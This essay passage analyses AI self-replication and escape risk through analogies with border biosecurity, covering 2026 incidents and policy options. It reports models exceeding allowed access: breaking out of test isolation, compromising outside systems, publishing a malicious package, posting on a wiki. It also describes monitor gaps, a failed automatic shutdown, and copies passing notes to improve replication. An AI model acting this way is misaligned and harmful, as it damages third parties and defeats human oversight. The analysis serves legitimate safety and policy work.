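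Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. Because these conditions made spreading easier, failure is more informative than success, as in the no-choice tests of biological control agents. The results are therefore good evidence that small models couldn't yet replicate unaided in October 2026, and weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 could spread through well-defended networks. But the instruction to spread was realistic, because somebody who released an agent on purpose could give it the same instruction.

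### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from several companies broke into outside computer systems. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that nobody had told them to target.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all in tests built by the same contractor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most software written in Python, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the model had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

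Meta had a similar case in August, after another misconfiguration by a testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it.

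Breaking into an outside system is not replication. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a single instance of a model was pursuing its assigned task. The company found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to conceal evidence. The malicious package shows that a model can use a software repository as a route, but the package didn't contain the model's weights.

Going from a break-in to replication may be easier inside an AI company, where the weights and processors are already present. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without authorisation. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models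 for solving problems aggressively and that more computing power would help them do so, which could give them a motive other than survival.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the controls it now uses. OpenAI trains its most capable models without internet access and uses its strongest models to test the barriers continually, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

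Disconnecting training from the internet blocks only some escape routes. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use a new model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI requires tests of the model's behaviour before this internal use and monitors the model afterwards, but no longer relies mainly on isolation.

### Rules for routes and rules for models

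Governments regulate wood packaging as a route for pests because they can't list every beetle that might be inside. The same argument applies to AI. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing how they protect their model weights.

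That threshold can miss models that matter for replication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 27 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would therefore need

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 operations

This is about a twentieth of the threshold, yet a model of that size succeeded in a third of the attempts by Air and colleagues. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also catch a great many harmless models. Securing a route protects against models of any size. Better passwords on household devices, for example, would also stop ordinary malicious software, so they would be useful even if no AI system ever replicated.

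Rules for individual models are still useful for the largest models, because few companies can train them and officials can easily find those companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with rules that use computing thresholds, and the company's separate framework for severe risks doesn't depend on those thresholds.

### Whether publication needs permission

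California requires developers to publish a report before deploying a model, but not to get approval. For published weights, this works like an empty prohibited list, under which any model may be released. A permitted list would require developers to show that a model was safe enough before publishing its weights.

The case for requiring permission to publish a model's weights is that publication, like the release of a biological control agent, cannot be undone. A company that offers a model only through its own computers can change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, other people can keep their copies and remove the safeguards. Offering a model through the company's computers before publishing it would give officials time to learn how it behaves, although they might still miss some dangerous abilities.

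Requiring permission to publish model weights would hamper research. Air and colleagues used Qwen's published weights, and Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.2 and a small Google model. Without published weights, outsiders would know much less about replication. Universities and small companies also use open models because they can study and modify them without asking the developer. A slow approval process could delay their work, as slow approvals have delayed biological control researchers.

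The break-even rule for plant imports also applies to releases of self-replicating AI. If a harmful release does k times as much harm as an average harmless one does good, refusal is justified when the chance of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + k). With k = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%, far below the 4% for American plant imports. Nobody has a credible value of k for published weights, so this calculation can't settle whether to refuse their release.

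A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit of open research. Developers could publish a model freely if it failed an end-to-end replication test, and would need approval only if it passed. ISPM 15 similarly exempts plywood because it is unlikely to carry pests. Developers would have to remove the model's safeguards and give it the best available tools before testing it, since users could do both after release.

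Even this rule may come too late to close the route. The weights of GLM-5.2 are already public, and a ban on the next such model wouldn't remove existing copies, just as an import ban wouldn't remove the Japanese knotweed already in Europe. The comparison is imperfect because later models could be considerably more dangerous than GLM-5.2, while a new knotweed plant is much like the old ones. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* also warns that heavy restrictions on mainstream models could push users towards less restricted ones, as a ban on one pet can push buyers towards another.

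### Checking what gets out

AI companies have no measure of leakage as good as New Zealand's random surveys of air passengers. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs.

This isn't a true leakage rate, because the company searched its own records and the result depended on how well the search worked. The first search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them while assembling records for an independent investigation by METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

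Outsiders also found an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged the omission and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Like farmers' reports of pests, such discoveries are valuable but depend on somebody happening to look.

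Random checks would be more practical for common faults than for rare ones. If one run in 47,000 contains a break-in, an inspector would need to review about 141,000 runs at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Misconfigured test environments are probably much more common than break-ins, and easier to check. An independent inspector could choose 300 environments at random and test whether each was offline. If 1% were online, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Such checks might have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's, all of which involved misconfigured connections.

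Inspectors could also mix records of known incidents into the material that a company's monitors review, and count how many the monitors flag. Anthropic tried something similar with its three main cases. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours in those cases, but a separate monitor that reviews runs afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. But past incidents are a limited test, because the next one may look different.

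### Testing safeguards in use

Approved ballast treatment systems sometimes fail to meet the D-2 limit on working ships, and AI safeguards can also fail in use. When OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

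OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works independently of the code that individual researchers write, and research models stop running if the system becomes unavailable. This is a better design than a shutdown that every team must install correctly. But the 35 seconds start when the order is given, so slow detection or a hesitant manager could still cause a long delay.

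Regular drills would show how well the whole process works. An outside inspector could trigger a harmless test alarm without warning and time how long the company took to stop the run. Twenty successful drills in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the drills would have to continue for years. Members of the US Congress want an "AI Kill Switch" law, and a legal power to order a shutdown would need the same kind of testing.

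OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies have structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would make a company explain why it expects its controls to work. But a document written before training is like type approval for a ship's ballast water equipment, which inspectors still need to check afterwards.

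### When one copy is enough

Border agencies can tolerate missing some organisms because most arrivals die out. Under the simple formula for arrivals, ten insects that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of founding a population pose a total risk of about 1%. A self-copying AI system might need only one successful escape, because it doesn't need a mate and its copies start with all the abilities of the original.

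A simple model shows when this difference matters. Suppose defenders shut down a share d of copies before they spread, and every other copy replaces itself with two new ones. The chance x that all the descendants of one copy eventually disappear satisfies

x = d + (1 − d)x²

Either defenders stop the first copy, or it produces two and both of their lines die out. If d is at least one half, every line eventually disappears. Otherwise x = d / (1 − d), which gives these results:

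| Copies shut down before they spread | Average number of new copies from each copy | Chance that one escape persists | Chance that at least one of ten persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 1.1 | 18% | 87% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 33% | 98% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 75% | Over 99.9% |

The number of escapes matters much more if each copy makes more than one new copy on average than if it makes fewer. Leakage is therefore tolerable only if defences outside the AI company keep the average at or below one. A company can't assume they do, so it has good reason to aim for far less leakage than a border agency would accept.

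Optimists reply that copies would still need computing power, money and concealment, and that each need would hold the average down. This argument is convincing for the largest models. According to Nolan, some are thought to have more than five trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A stolen copy would need similar equipment, and somebody would have to supply and pay for the electricity.

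Small models avoid much of this cost by running on other people's devices, but a model that needs 15 TV boxes can't run until it controls that many. A species faces a similar problem when its members are too scattered to find mates. Small models are also worse at finding new machines and fixing mistakes. So the copies that are easiest to hide are currently the least able to spread, but this protection weakens as small models improve.

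The simple model leaves out two effects. Copies may improve as they spread. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. This is a limited form of the adaptation described as a danger in the study reported by TechRadar. But copies with the same weights and software also have the same weaknesses, so one security update might stop many of them at once.

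Anthropic expects a replicator built on small models to double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 after a month and a million after two. Responders who acted within a week would have only about five infected devices to deal with. Companies haven't always acted that quickly. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, but the company didn't tell the authorities until September.

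A population that persists wouldn't necessarily do much damage, just as many alien species never become invasive. The copies might only use a little electricity and slow down some televisions. But defenders would have trouble predicting the damage, especially if somebody had released the copies to commit crimes.

### Working without a border

New Zealand can require ships and aircraft to arrive at approved ports and airports, but a government can't easily stop internet traffic for inspection. Model weights can cross a border in minutes, and one country's rules don't bind developers elsewhere. Every country is therefore exposed to releases in other countries, much as a European Union member is exposed to pests that enter through other members.

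The size of a model's weights partly substitutes for a border. At one byte per parameter, a five-trillion-parameter model takes up five terabytes, which would take about four and a half days to send over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second. That gives the developer time to notice the transfer. A 26-billion-parameter model would take about 35 minutes, so the same limit would do little to contain it.

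Governments can still regulate the devices that small models might run on, because most are physical goods that companies import and sell. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices since 2024. Such rules apply regardless of which model attacks a device or where its developer is based. They don't cover devices people already own, some of which will stay connected for years without another security update.
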